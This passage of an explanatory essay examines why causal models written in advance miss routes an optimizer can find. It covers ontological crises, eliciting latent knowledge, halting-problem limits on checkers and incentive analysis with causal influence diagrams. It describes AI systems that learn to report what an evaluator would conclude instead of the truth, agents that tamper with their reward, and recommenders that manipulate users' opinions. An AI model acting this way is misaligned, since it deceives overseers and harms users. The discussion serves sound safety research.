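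As a compromise, they suggest counting only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. Suppose someone wants to know how a week of smoking would affect their heart. A study whose participants also start exercising hard to compensate doesn't answer the question, because exercising is not part of the simplest way to take up smoking. But which way is simplest depends on how simplicity is measured. In their example, a person can stand in any of six places, with places 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd-numbered places are worth +1 and even-numbered places −1, so a person who picks a place on the left at random wins two times in three. If picking at random is the simplest way to go left, the model "left wins two times in three" is correct. If the simplest way is to walk the fewest steps, the person always ends up in place 2 and loses.

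An optimizer has no reason to choose the simplest way by either measure. If it has to go right, the model predicts it will win one time in three, but it can walk to place 5 and win every time.

Coarse variables are sometimes better than fine ones. If heart disease depended only on the sum of LDL and HDL, every way of raising that sum by 10 would have the same effect. Jørgensen and colleagues show that in such a case, the model with one combined variable can satisfy the stricter rule while the detailed model violates it, because some actions change both LDL and HDL at once.

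They also argue that causal abstraction rests on an infinite regress. Under the theory, a researcher decides whether a diet sets total cholesterol by checking whether it sets LDL and HDL in a permitted way, and that check requires a still finer model. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where a researcher can set the activation of a single unit directly, so there is no doubt about what counts as an intervention.

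Many practical models avoid the circle because people agree in advance which physical actions count as setting a variable. A school, for example, can decide that writing a number in the register counts as setting the score, and the reversed model then fails. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that intuition about what counts often works well enough, but doubt that it can support models whose variables a machine has learned from raw data. Intuition also helps little with new kinds of action, because people have not yet agreed what those actions count as.

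### A goal written in an abandoned model

In the clinic, the designer has the wrong variables, but an optimizer can also discover that its own are wrong. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls it an ontological crisis when an agent's goal is defined in one ontology (the variables and categories its model uses to describe the world) and the agent then adopts another. Suppose an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

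One solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximizing the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc objects that a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and that the agent may try to manipulate it.

He proposes translating the goal instead. In his models, the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states, each action moves it to another state with some probability, and each state produces a sensor reading. The translation is a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to.

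To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones and looks for a pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other. The agent translates a new state into old states, predicts the result of an action with the old model, translates that result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the opposite direction, and also compares the sensor readings. The best pair of maps has the smallest total mismatch, which de Blanc calculates using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

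De Blanc tests the method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Then it learns there are five cells. He runs his program ten times from random starting values, and the best result is as follows.

| New cell | Old cell it maps to |
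|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor gets a value of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the right end.

Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells. The same map gives the fourth cell of the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. That cell is second from the right, as the old third cell was, but it is not third from the left. If the designer chose the old cell because it is three steps from a door on the left, the agent is now in the wrong place. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, and neither model includes the designer's reason.

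The value of 0.5 is also hard to interpret. An agent in the middle cell knows exactly where it is, so 0.5 cannot represent uncertainty about its location. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is roughly true for the old corridor, where each inner cell returns to itself about 85 percent of the time, but the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself only 28 percent of the time.

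De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. The program found several local optima, so different runs can produce different maps. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, so it doesn't cover an optimizer that gains a new way of acting on the world.

Even a perfect translation keeps any flaws in the original goal. Suppose an agent has to lower total cholesterol and then discovers LDL and HDL. The obvious map adds the two values, which preserves everything the old goal depended on. The agent still values all patients with a total of 200 equally, whether their risk is 100 or 250, but it now knows it can lower the total by cutting HDL alone.

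### Asking an AI about variables it may not have

A designer might try to avoid these problems by asking the agent what it has found out. The clinic could ask it whether the patients are healthier before rewarding a lower total. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the difficulty with this in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) summarize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* as finding a way to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. Part of the problem is what the 2021 report calls ontology mismatch, where the system may describe the world in different variables from the people who question it.

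Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that add nodes for an agent's decisions and the quantity it is trained to maximize. In their running example, an AI system receives a weather report with temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers' feedback cannot depend on it directly, but sunshine affects the measurements and the system may be able to infer it.

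One paper distinguishes a model of the environment from a model of the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it matches the environment, and honest if it is the most probable value according to the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. The paper proves that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests training for honesty by rewarding correct answers.

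Friedl and colleagues' main theorem shows why training on human labels may fail to produce an honest AI system. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a system learns to predict the labels. In training, every piece of code is simple enough for the engineer to judge correctly. An honest system would report whether the code is correct, but another system could learn to report what the engineer would conclude. Both would get perfect marks in training and differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call the second system an evaluation simulator. They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, any training strategy that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may produce a simulator. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn their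 pattern, every fully capable agent will be a simulator.

The theorem doesn't show how likely the simulator is, so a strategy could fail to guarantee honesty and still usually produce it. The theorem also doesn't rule out strategies that favor some capable agents over others, for example by inspecting how a system works internally. Friedl and colleagues suggest this for future work.

All of this assumes that the agent's model and the true model of the environment have the same variables, that developers and agent agree on the list, and that every question clearly refers to one variable on it. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions set ontology mismatch aside. Their negative result still applies without them, because a strategy that guaranteed honesty in general would also have to guarantee it when the variables are shared. But without them, it is no longer clear what the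 strategy should aim for.

Their definition of an honest answer requires the probability of each value of the variable in the agent's model, which doesn't exist if the model lacks that variable. Sometimes the agent can easily work out the answer from variables it does have. If a doctor asks for a patient's total cholesterol and the agent tracks LDL and HDL, it can add them up. But suppose the agent in the corridor has learned that there are five cells and is standing in the middle one, and someone who believes there are four asks which cell it is in. By de Blanc's map, the most probable answer is the second cell, by 0.503 to 0.496. Because the corridor is symmetrical, this difference probably reflects only where the program stopped searching. Whether "the second cell" is an honest answer would then depend on the program's random starting values.

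A more general repair, based on causal abstraction, is to look for a function τ from the agent's variables to the developers' and define an honest answer as τ applied to the agent's best guess. But several functions may fit all the past data. Suppose an agent that manages the school predicts pupils' behavior in detail without any variable for skill. In every past record, the pupils who could answer unfamiliar questions could also explain their method, so either ability could serve as a translation of "skill". The agent then finds a way of teaching that lets pupils answer unfamiliar questions correctly but not explain how. When the head asks whether skill has risen, one translation gives yes and the other gives no. The simulator can still answer by reporting whatever the head would conclude from the evidence. To say which answer is honest, the head would have to decide what "skill" means in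 this new case.

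## Could any model written in advance list the routes an optimizer will find?

The head would find it easier to decide what "skill" means before a new way of teaching appears, but that requires knowing which new ways are possible. The repairs to the graph had the same limitation, since a regime variable or a longer list of interventions covers only changes somebody has thought of. Some researchers argue that nobody could think of every change, even in principle. Others have built models meant to cover changes their designers did not foresee.

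### The uses of a screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and collaborators including Giuseppe Longo and Andrea Roli argue that nobody can list in advance all the uses of a thing. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) gives the example of a screwdriver, which has an indefinite number of uses, alone or with other objects. Unlike the whole numbers, these uses have no natural order. The paper concludes from these two premises that no algorithm can list all the uses or, in general, search for a new one.

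*A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) adds the example of someone who ties the screwdriver to a stick and spears fish with it. The paper claims that many innovations are discoveries of this kind rather than new combinations of established uses. Similarly, a designer can list every object in the school's exam room, including the water bottles, without realizing that a pupil could print formulas on the inside of a bottle's label.

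Kauffman's group distinguishes being unable to list the possible outcomes in advance from ordinary unpredictability. Nobody can predict the roll of a die, but everyone knows the six possible results. In evolution, on their account, new organisms and habitats create new possibilities, and people learn which features matter only after natural selection has acted on them. *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (Pessoa, 2024) argues that a graph with a fixed set of nodes presupposes that someone can list all the relevant parts beforehand, which Pessoa thinks is feasible in some cases but generally impossible in biology.

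The lack of a natural order is a weak reason to conclude that uses can't be listed, because a list can use any order. A computer can print every string of letters and spaces, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and this list would include every use that can be described in English. "Tie the screwdriver to a stick to spear fish" has 44 characters, so it would appear among the 27^44, or about 10^63, strings of that length. But nearly every line would be gibberish, and someone would still have to find out which of the others describe something that works. The list is therefore about as useful as a variable X that stands for "anything else that affects the score".

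Kauffman's conclusion about searching is too strong as well. Thompson's evolutionary algorithm had no list of uses for silicon, yet it found one that engineers had not described. It tested each change on a real chip, so arguably the algorithm did not make the discovery alone. That doesn't help a designer, because an optimizer with access to the real system can find a route without a list, while a designer needs a list to forbid routes one by one.

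Rosinger (2009) criticizes a related proposal of Kauffman's for moving beyond theories that explain everything by ordinary physical causes. He doubts that such a loose approach could produce theories precise enough to build an airplane that Kauffman would agree to fly in. This objection doesn't address the claim about lists, but the airplane example does illustrate that engineers can predict how a wing will behave in flight without knowing every other use people might find for it.

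*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) tests the claim more carefully by treating each large-scale variable as a way of grouping a system's detailed states. Temperature, for example, groups together all arrangements of molecules that are equally hot. A finite system has finitely many groupings, so a complete list exists. For a system with infinitely many on/off parts, even an endless list leaves out most of the groupings, just as an endless list leaves out most of the real numbers.

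Palessandro warns against reading too much into this, because most of those groupings have no physical meaning. Once an analyst specifies what to predict, it may again be possible to list the groupings that matter. Kauffman's claim therefore holds strictly only for infinite systems, and only if every conceivable grouping counts as a possible variable.

### A program that may never finish

Computer science sets a different limit. If the head may run programs on the school's computers, no checker can correctly tell the designer, for every program, whether it has an arrow into the register. For any program P that leaves the register alone, the designer could write a new program that runs P and then writes a 3 into the register. The new program changes the register only if P finishes, so a checker that was right about every program would also determine whether any given P finishes. Alan Turing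 proved in the 1930s that this is impossible.

The proof assumes that a checker H can tell whether any program will finish on any given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of another program and uses H to check whether that program would finish if given its own text. D runs forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When D receives its own text, it finishes exactly if it does not finish. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

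Palessandro turns this into a result about which variables matter. His system has a display and an endless row of hidden switches, numbered from 1, whose settings never change. At each step the system copies the setting of at most one switch to the display, and an observer wants to predict the next few readings. If the next three steps copy switches 2, 5 and 2, the observer needs to know only the current reading and the settings of switches 2 and 5.

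In one version, the system copies the switches in order, so the observer knows when each will matter. In the other, it runs all possible programs side by side, a step of each at a time, and copies switch n once program n, given the number n as input, finishes. So switch n will matter at some point if and only if program n finishes on that input. The observer has a complete list of switches and can compute what the system will do at any given step, but no procedure can determine for every switch whether it will ever matter.

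If switch 5 is ever going to matter, an observer who keeps the system running will eventually see it happen, but if it never will, the observer may wait forever without finding out. The designer wants to confirm the second case, in which the causal graph needs no arrow from switch 5.

One reply is that real computers are finite. A machine with 300 bits of memory has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without stopping or receiving input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Palessandro proves that his questions always have an answer in a finite system, but notes that finding it may take more time, memory or energy than anyone has. At a billion billion steps a second, 2^300 steps would take about 10^72 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.

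A deadline helps more, because the designer can find out whether a program will write to the register before the end of term by running it on a separate machine for that long. This works for a program that takes no input. If the program reads a 64-bit number, it has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing a billion of them a second would take nearly 600 years.

The best reply is that the designer can reject programs. Turing's result rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that accepts only programs it can verify. For example, the checker could reject any program that contains an instruction to write to the register. It would then reject "run P, then write a 3" whether or not P finishes, so it would also reject some harmless programs. The school could also lock the register by denying every program permission to write to it.

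Such a checker covers only the channels its author has in mind. A program with no instruction to write to the register can still display the answer file on the pupils' screens. Layzell's evolved radios received signals through copper tracks that nobody had thought of as an aerial. A designer can avoid the halting problem by using a checker that rejects some useful programs, but must still decide which variables to list.

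### What a capable agent must have learned

The optimizer may also know the system better than the designer does. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it adapts well to a large enough set of changes there. An older result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, the good regulator theorem of 1970, often serves as support for a similar claim, but Richens and Everitt point out that what it strictly proves can be trivial. Their own theorem has these conditions:

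- The environment is a fixed set of variables without loops. Each variable has finitely many values, and the set includes every common cause of its members.
- The agent makes one decision, which does not influence any variable that affects its payoff. Predicting a pupil's result qualifies, but teaching the pupil does not.
- The best policy depends on how the variables are distributed, so no single policy is best in every environment.
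- The agent knows which change has occurred, and its average payoff falls short of the best possible one by at most δ.
- This holds for every "local" intervention, which resets a variable or remaps its values without consulting other variables, and for every random mixture of such interventions.

If δ is 0, then for almost all environments the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the payoff. If δ is small, they are enough to reconstruct an approximate model, which may lack weak arrows.

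In the proof, an observer infers probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for correctly predicting whether a pupil will pass, and pupils who have seen the answer key pass with probability 0.8. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the agent that the school will randomly either show the pupil the key, with probability q, or fail the pupil regardless of their answers. The chance of a pass is then 0.8q, so a perfect agent switches from predicting a fail to predicting a pass at q = 0.625, where the chance is one half. The observer divides 0.5 by 0.625 and gets 0.8.

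The observer then repeats the exercise with pupils who have not seen the key. If their chance of passing is 0.6, the agent switches at q = 0.833, so the observer learns that the key affects the result. The observer learns less from an agent with a δ of 0.05. In the first exercise, that agent could switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, which gives estimates from 0.76 to 0.84. The observer could therefore miss an arrow that changed the probability by only a point or two.

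The theorem's fixed set of variables is the environment's, and the designer's graph may include only some of them. Leaked answers affect scores whether or not the designer has thought of them, so an agent that copes with every change in the school, including leaks, must have learned what leaks do. This gives us good reason to expect a capable agent's model to cover more than the designer's.

Richens and Everitt's theorem shows how to recover a complete causal model, so it is a poor reason to conclude that none could exist. They suggest that people could extract causal models from capable agents to understand the systems those agents control. But the observer must know the list of variables and be able to say what would happen if someone changed each one. A designer could use the method to learn that the coefficient on leaked answers is 4, but only after thinking of leaked answers as a variable.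 For the same reason, the designer can't confirm that an agent copes with all changes. Richens and Everitt also say that interventions cannot represent a change in the set of variables, so their theorem does not cover an optimizer that adds a variable to the world.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, as the actions of any optimizer of a school or a bank would. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires only that the agent do well on average, not in the worst case, but its results do not cover counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which change has occurred, so any model they have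 must be implicit in their memory of what they have seen.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue a sequence of goals. Suppose an action leads from one state to another with probability P, and the agent can handle sequences of up to n goals with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. Its behavior then determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

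√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent with no avoidable failures (δ = 0) and sequences of 51 goals, the error is at most 0.1 if P is one half. If P is 0.001, the bound is about 0.006, six times P, so the agent may treat an action that works one time in a thousand as impossible. An agent that cares only about its next step doesn't need to learn these probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and transition probabilities that never change.

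### Physics as the fixed graph

A defender of models written in advance can point out that pupils, circuits and banks all consist of particles that obey the same unchanging laws. On this view, a new arrow between large-scale variables is only a new arrangement of old parts. *Lifeworld Analysis*, a study of how people use everyday objects, describes people prying open a lid with the handle of a spoon or fishing acorns out of an exhaust duct with a pen. In such cases, the object's underlying physical properties "show through" its customary use. The spoon was always stiff enough to pry with, so a model that recorded the stiffness, size and strength of everything in the kitchen would already have included what the new use depends on.

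Palessandro assumes a fixed and complete microscopic description. But the designer needs large-scale variables, and the possible ways to group microscopic states into such variables quickly outnumber the states themselves.

| On/off switches | Detailed states | Ways to group the states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,140 |
| 4 | 16 | about 10.5 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | a number with nearly 2,000 digits |

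For the system in each row, we know every possible state, but we still have to work out which grouping of states will matter when an optimizer starts acting on it. A school is far more complicated than ten switches, and nobody could write down its detailed state on a single morning, let alone compute the next one. Palessandro concludes that a complete list of microscopic states does not provide a usable catalog of large-scale descriptions.

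The laws of physics also have no term for the goal or the proxy. To tell whether an arrangement of particles raises the score, a designer must specify which arrangements count as a 3 in the register. A definition that covers ink on paper and magnetized patches on a disk would need extending if the school bought a new kind of computer. Specifying which arrangements of a pupil's brain count as skill is much harder, and it raises the same problem as de Blanc's agent, whose goal had to survive a change of model. A designer who could write that definition and check each pupil against it would no longer need a test.

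The argument from physics is therefore correct but gives the designer little help. It does undermine the idea that new routes come from nowhere. Designers can also use it to think of more routes, by asking what an object could physically do as well as what people normally do with it.

### Models that generate variables by rule

Some models contain rules that produce variables as needed, which places them between a short list of variables and a complete model of the physics. For example, a designer can write that each pupil i has a teaching level, a skill and a score, with the same equations for everyone, and the model then covers a school of any size. Lange and Kording credit Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard with a formal treatment of causal reasoning when the number of variables is unknown, which the two call open-universe reasoning. Spencer Peters and Joseph Halpern have extended structural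 causal models to infinitely many variables, which a process in continuous time requires. Other researchers write the causal model as a computer program, so that an intervention overrides a variable as the program runs.

In a model with infinitely many variables, having no loops doesn't guarantee exactly one solution, as it does in a finite one. For example, an endless row of on/off variables with the equations X1 := X2, X2 := X3, X3 := X4 and so on has no loop, but the equations hold both when every variable is 0 and when every variable is 1. Peters and Halpern avoid such problems by having the model specify the outcome of each intervention directly, instead of deriving it from equations.

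How much a rule can anticipate depends on how broadly its author defines the kinds of thing it covers. Suppose the designer of the school's scheme writes one line for every pupil i and every document d in the building:

M_i := G_i + Σ_d c(d) S(d, i) + U_i

Here S(d, i) is 1 if pupil i has read document d before the test and 0 otherwise, and c(d) is the number of marks a pupil gains by reading document d. With 500 pupils and 40 documents, this line creates 20,000 variables. One of the documents is the answer key, so the model includes the leak even if the designer never thought of it. It also covers a photograph a pupil takes of the key next year.

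The rule misses teachers who dictate the answers, because it covers only documents. The designer could widen the kind to "any source of information", which covers dictation but not a teacher who changes the marks afterward. Widening also makes the coefficients harder to specify, since few people could say how many marks an arbitrary source of information is worth, whereas anyone can count the marks that a written page gives away. Rules can therefore cover many routes the designer didn't list, but only if those routes are instances of a kind the designer has already described.

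*The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (Devereaux and Koppl, 2024) adopts a division of novelty into three types, similar to the three modes of change in *A Matter of Time*. A change can give existing variables new values, add a variable or relationship that fits the existing theory, or require a new theory. Rules deal well with new values and with new variables of the kinds they define, but they do not help when the kinds themselves are wrong, as when doctors wrote rules about each patient's total cholesterol.

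Devereaux and Koppl go further and argue that someone inside an open-ended system can never have a complete account of what is possible there. This follows largely from their definition of such systems as ones that generate new possibilities without limit. That definition does not establish whether a particular school or bank behaves this way over the few years that matter to its designer.

The broadest possible rule would include every program up to some length. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, and a list of them all would include any that correctly describes how the school works. The designer still couldn't pick out the correct program, because the school's records also fit every program that differs from it only in what it predicts about events that haven't happened yet, just as they fit every coefficient on leaked answers.

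### Revising the model after a surprise

If a designer can't write the full model in advance, the next best thing is a good way to revise it. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed a rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, for how people should update their beliefs when they become aware of a possibility they had never considered. The rule keeps the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities the same and assigns some probability to the new one.

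Suppose the designer sees a jump in scores and assigns a 60 percent probability to better teaching, 30 percent to drilling and 10 percent to luck. Then someone mentions that answers can leak. If the designer assigns leaks a 50 percent probability, the others fall to 30, 15 and 5 percent, so teaching is still twice as likely as drilling. The 50 percent has to come from judgment or evidence because the rule does not determine it, and it matters more to the designer than the ratios do.

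The computer scientists Craig Innes and Alex Lascarides have built a learner that can start out unaware of actions or variables it needs to succeed. It explores, takes advice from an expert, and adds what it discovers to its causal model of the decision. They prove that it eventually learns the best behavior, assuming that the decision problem stays the same while it learns and that its adviser knows about the missing pieces. The school may not have a willing adviser, because the person who knows most about the missing route may be the head, who is using it.

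*A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* praises a similar workaround in Liane Gabora's computer model of how artifacts evolve. Earlier programs described each artifact with a fixed string of symbols, while hers lets users propose new attributes as they go. The model can therefore represent a use that no one listed at the start, once a user notices it and adds it.

All these methods act after a surprise, so their value depends on how often surprises arrive. Suppose the designer needs one year to notice a route and close it, and the head puts all ten units of effort into the route while it is open and into teaching otherwise. The table below shows the average skill over many years.

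| The head finds a new route | Share of years with an open route | Average mean skill |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten years | 10 percent | 9 |
| Every three years | 33 percent | 6.7 |
| Every year | 100 percent | 0 |

In the last row, the designer's model improves every year, but the pupils never benefit because the head has moved on to another route by the time the model includes the previous one. Revising the model this way works well against a slow optimizer but fails against a fast one. A designer can gain time by measuring more often or by requiring a delay before the head carries out any new plan, but neither helps the pupils who have already left school without learning anything.

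Designers can also look for unexpected routes themselves before the optimizer finds them. Lange and Kording describe how people cope with an open-ended world by exploring out of curiosity and building new causal models on the spot. Devereaux and Koppl claim that in such a world, random or intuitive searches can yield as much knowledge as logical ones. If so, this would favor hiring people to attack the scheme in whatever way occurs to them over checking a graph arrow by arrow. However, they derive the claim from their theory, not from an experiment.

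### Kinds of route, particular routes, and the chance of an unlisted one

A modeler can list in advance the kinds of change an optimizer could make to a given graph. The list is short, and the modeler can check most of its entries systematically. But one entry, "bring in a variable," covers everything nobody has thought of, and the list fits poorly when the graph's variables stop describing the world.

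A designer can list the particular routes when they control every available action, as with programs in a restricted language that run on an isolated machine. Nobody has produced such a list for a school or a financial system. Neither Kauffman's argument nor Turing's proof shows that one is impossible, because both strictly hold only when something is infinite. In practice, though, a finite system can have far more possible routes than anyone could examine, and finding out which ones work usually means trying them.

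Testers can sometimes estimate the chance that an unlisted route exists. Suppose they try to raise the school's scores without teaching, and succeed 50 times by 12 different routes, five of which they found only once. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Turing, estimates the probability that the next success will use a new route by dividing the number of routes found exactly once by the number of successes. In this example, the estimate is 5/50, or 10 percent.

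If all 300 of the testers' independent attempts fail, they can be 95 percent confident that a single attempt succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. But if the success rate is just under 1 percent, an optimizer that makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to find a route, since the chance that all of them fail is about 0.99^1000, or 0.00004.

Both estimates assume that the optimizer searches the same way the testers do, only for longer. A stronger optimizer may combine changes that the testers tried only one at a time, such as leaking the answer file and installing the program that displays it.

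## What can a fixed graph still be relied on to show?

A designer who can't list every route an optimizer could take has to work with an incomplete graph. Only some conclusions from that graph would still hold if the missing parts were added. A kind of graph that shows what an optimizer has reason to influence can help identify those conclusions.

### Paths from a decision to a reward

The causal influence diagrams that Friedl and colleagues used to define honesty add two kinds of node to a causal graph. A decision node has no equation until an agent chooses a policy for it, and the arrows into it show what the agent can see when it decides. A utility node is a quantity the agent maximizes, and no arrows leave it. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues use these diagrams to work out an agent's incentives from the arrows alone.

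In one example, an algorithm chooses posts to show a user, and its designers reward it for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, and they don't want the algorithm to change the user's opinions to make clicks more predictable.

Suppose a calm user clicks on any post with probability 0.2, an angry user clicks with probability 0.5, and political posts make users angry. An algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by showing political posts, which earn a click half the time. If the user saw the same political post but had the opinions they would have had after a neutral one, the probability of a click would drop to 0.2. Because changing the opinions changes the reward, the algorithm has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

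They prove that a diagram with one decision admits such an incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. "Admits" means that at least one set of equations that fits the arrows produces the incentive. If there is no such path, no set of equations that fits the arrows can produce it.

This suggests that the algorithm's designers could reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts would still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions would no longer affect the reward, so the algorithm would gain nothing by changing them.

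### Which verdicts survive a larger graph?

Adding variables or arrows to a graph never removes an existing path. If a graph admits an incentive to control X, so does every larger graph that contains it, provided the additions don't create a loop. A designer who finds a path from posts through opinions to clicks can therefore trust the warning that the system may have an incentive to control opinions, however much the graph leaves out.

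A path is much less useful as a reassurance. The school's graph has a path from the head's decision through teaching and skill to the score, so it admits an incentive to control skill. Both the path and the formal incentive remain after the designer adds the leaked answers. With all ten units of effort in leaks, the mean score is 40, and it would be 50 if skill alone took the value it would have had after ten units of teaching. But the head can't put the same ten units into both, and chooses the leaks. The criterion shows that skill matters to the score, not that raising skill is the best use of effort. Everitt and colleagues note that the criterion can't compare the strengths of incentives.

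When a graph admits no incentive, that result depends on a missing arrow, and adding one arrow can overturn it. Suppose the company in the redesigned system retrains its model of users each month on their recent clicks. This month's posts then change opinions, the opinions change next month's model, and the model determines next month's reward, which restores the path through opinions. Everitt and colleagues warn about this and suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the company offered that post alone.

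Some verdicts of "no incentive" would take more added arrows to overturn than others. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well on a test. Illness among the students affects attendance and so the test, but the lecturer can't influence it. Adding one arrow, from the decision to illness, would create an incentive to influence illness. For reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, it would take two arrows, one from the decision to the reviews and one from the reviews to the test.

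Carey and colleagues introduced this kind of incentive because an earlier definition also counted variables that the agent could not influence. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no means of doing so. The older definition predicts behavior badly, but it gives the designer a useful list of variables to guard, since adding one arrow to the graph would create a real incentive for most of them. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about graphs that only approximate reality in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They mention that certain sequences of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to alter its own reward.

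Designers can also enforce a missing arrow instead of assuming it. The 2019 paper analyzes Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a system that answers questions. A system rewarded for correct answers has an incentive to make its answers come true, for instance by predicting a bankruptcy that the prediction then causes. Armstrong's version flips a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened. Either the answer can't affect the world or the world can't affect the reward, so there is never a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward. This holds only as long as nobody reads an answer after tails.

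Removing an arrow from a causal graph can't create a new path, so if the graph admits no incentive to control X, it still admits none after any number of arrows are removed. Removal can eliminate an incentive, though, as when teachers start dictating answers. The path from skill to score then disappears, and so does the head's incentive to raise skill.

### What an agent would like to know

Conclusions about the value of information are less stable. A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by seeing it before deciding. For a variable that the decision doesn't affect, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows value of information if and only if the variable is d-connected to a utility that the decision does affect, given the decision and everything else the agent sees.

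A new observation therefore changes the test, because the test then holds that observation constant too. In an example from the 2019 paper, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat to stay fit. The right number depends on physical activity, which the system can't see. A fitness tracker counts steps, and a separate program estimates walking distance from the step count alone. If the system sees only the distance estimate, the estimate is useful. If it also sees the step count, the estimate adds nothing. Adding an arrow from the step count to the decision thus overturns the verdict that the estimate has value, and removing the arrow restores it.

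Observing a collider, such as skill, can also make another variable valuable. A program that has to predict pupils' talent gains nothing from records of teaching alone, but if it also observes skill, it can subtract teaching from skill to get talent exactly.

| Verdict from the small graph | New arrow elsewhere | New observation for the agent | Cut arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits an incentive to control X | Stands | Stands | Can fall |
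| Admits no incentive to control X | Can fall | Stands | Stands |
| Admits value in seeing X | Stands | Can fall | Can fall |
| Admits no value in seeing X | Can fall | Can fall | Can fall |

The table assumes a single decision, no loops and the same variables throughout. The third row also assumes that the new arrow doesn't make X an effect of the decision. In the last row, a cut matters only if the arrow leads into the decision.

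Only the first verdict, a warning, holds whatever an optimizer might add to the graph. Designers usually want the second, which can fail when someone finds a new arrow. Everitt and colleagues accept that their method requires the causal relationships to be known, but say these often follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. This is a fair defense of the arrow from predicted clicks to reward, which the designers wrote themselves, but not of leaving out an arrow from posts to next month's model. The 2019 paper suggests repeating the analysis for several possible graphs when the structure is uncertain. This makes the verdict more reliable, but it can still fail if the true structure is not among the graphs tried.

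### Missing arrows as alarms

Missing arrows make a graph testable, so they can also help the designer notice that it has failed. Observing a dependence that the graph rules out is evidence that the graph is wrong, though it may still be wrong even when the independences it predicts are observed.

In the school, the designer can check for drilling without observing skill by using the second test, whose answers never leak. The gap between a pupil's two scores is normally unrelated to teaching, so a gap that varies with teaching suggests drilling.

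If drilling adds an extra point to M for each unit of teaching, the gap has a correlation of 0.58 with teaching. About 20 pupils are enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation at the 5 percent significance level. If each unit of teaching adds only a tenth of a point, the correlation is 0.07, and the designer needs about 1,600 pupils for the same chance.

The alarm doesn't identify the cause. Drilling would set it off, but so would a generous marker who happened to have the best-taught classes. It can also go off by chance. Each time a designer runs ten independent tests at the 5 percent level, there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

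An independence check does not detect a leak that reaches every pupil equally. If every pupil sees ten units of the answer key, every score on the first test rises by 40 points. The gap between the tests is then about 40 instead of 0, but it is still unrelated to teaching. The check only covers how variables vary together, so the designer has to watch the averages as well.

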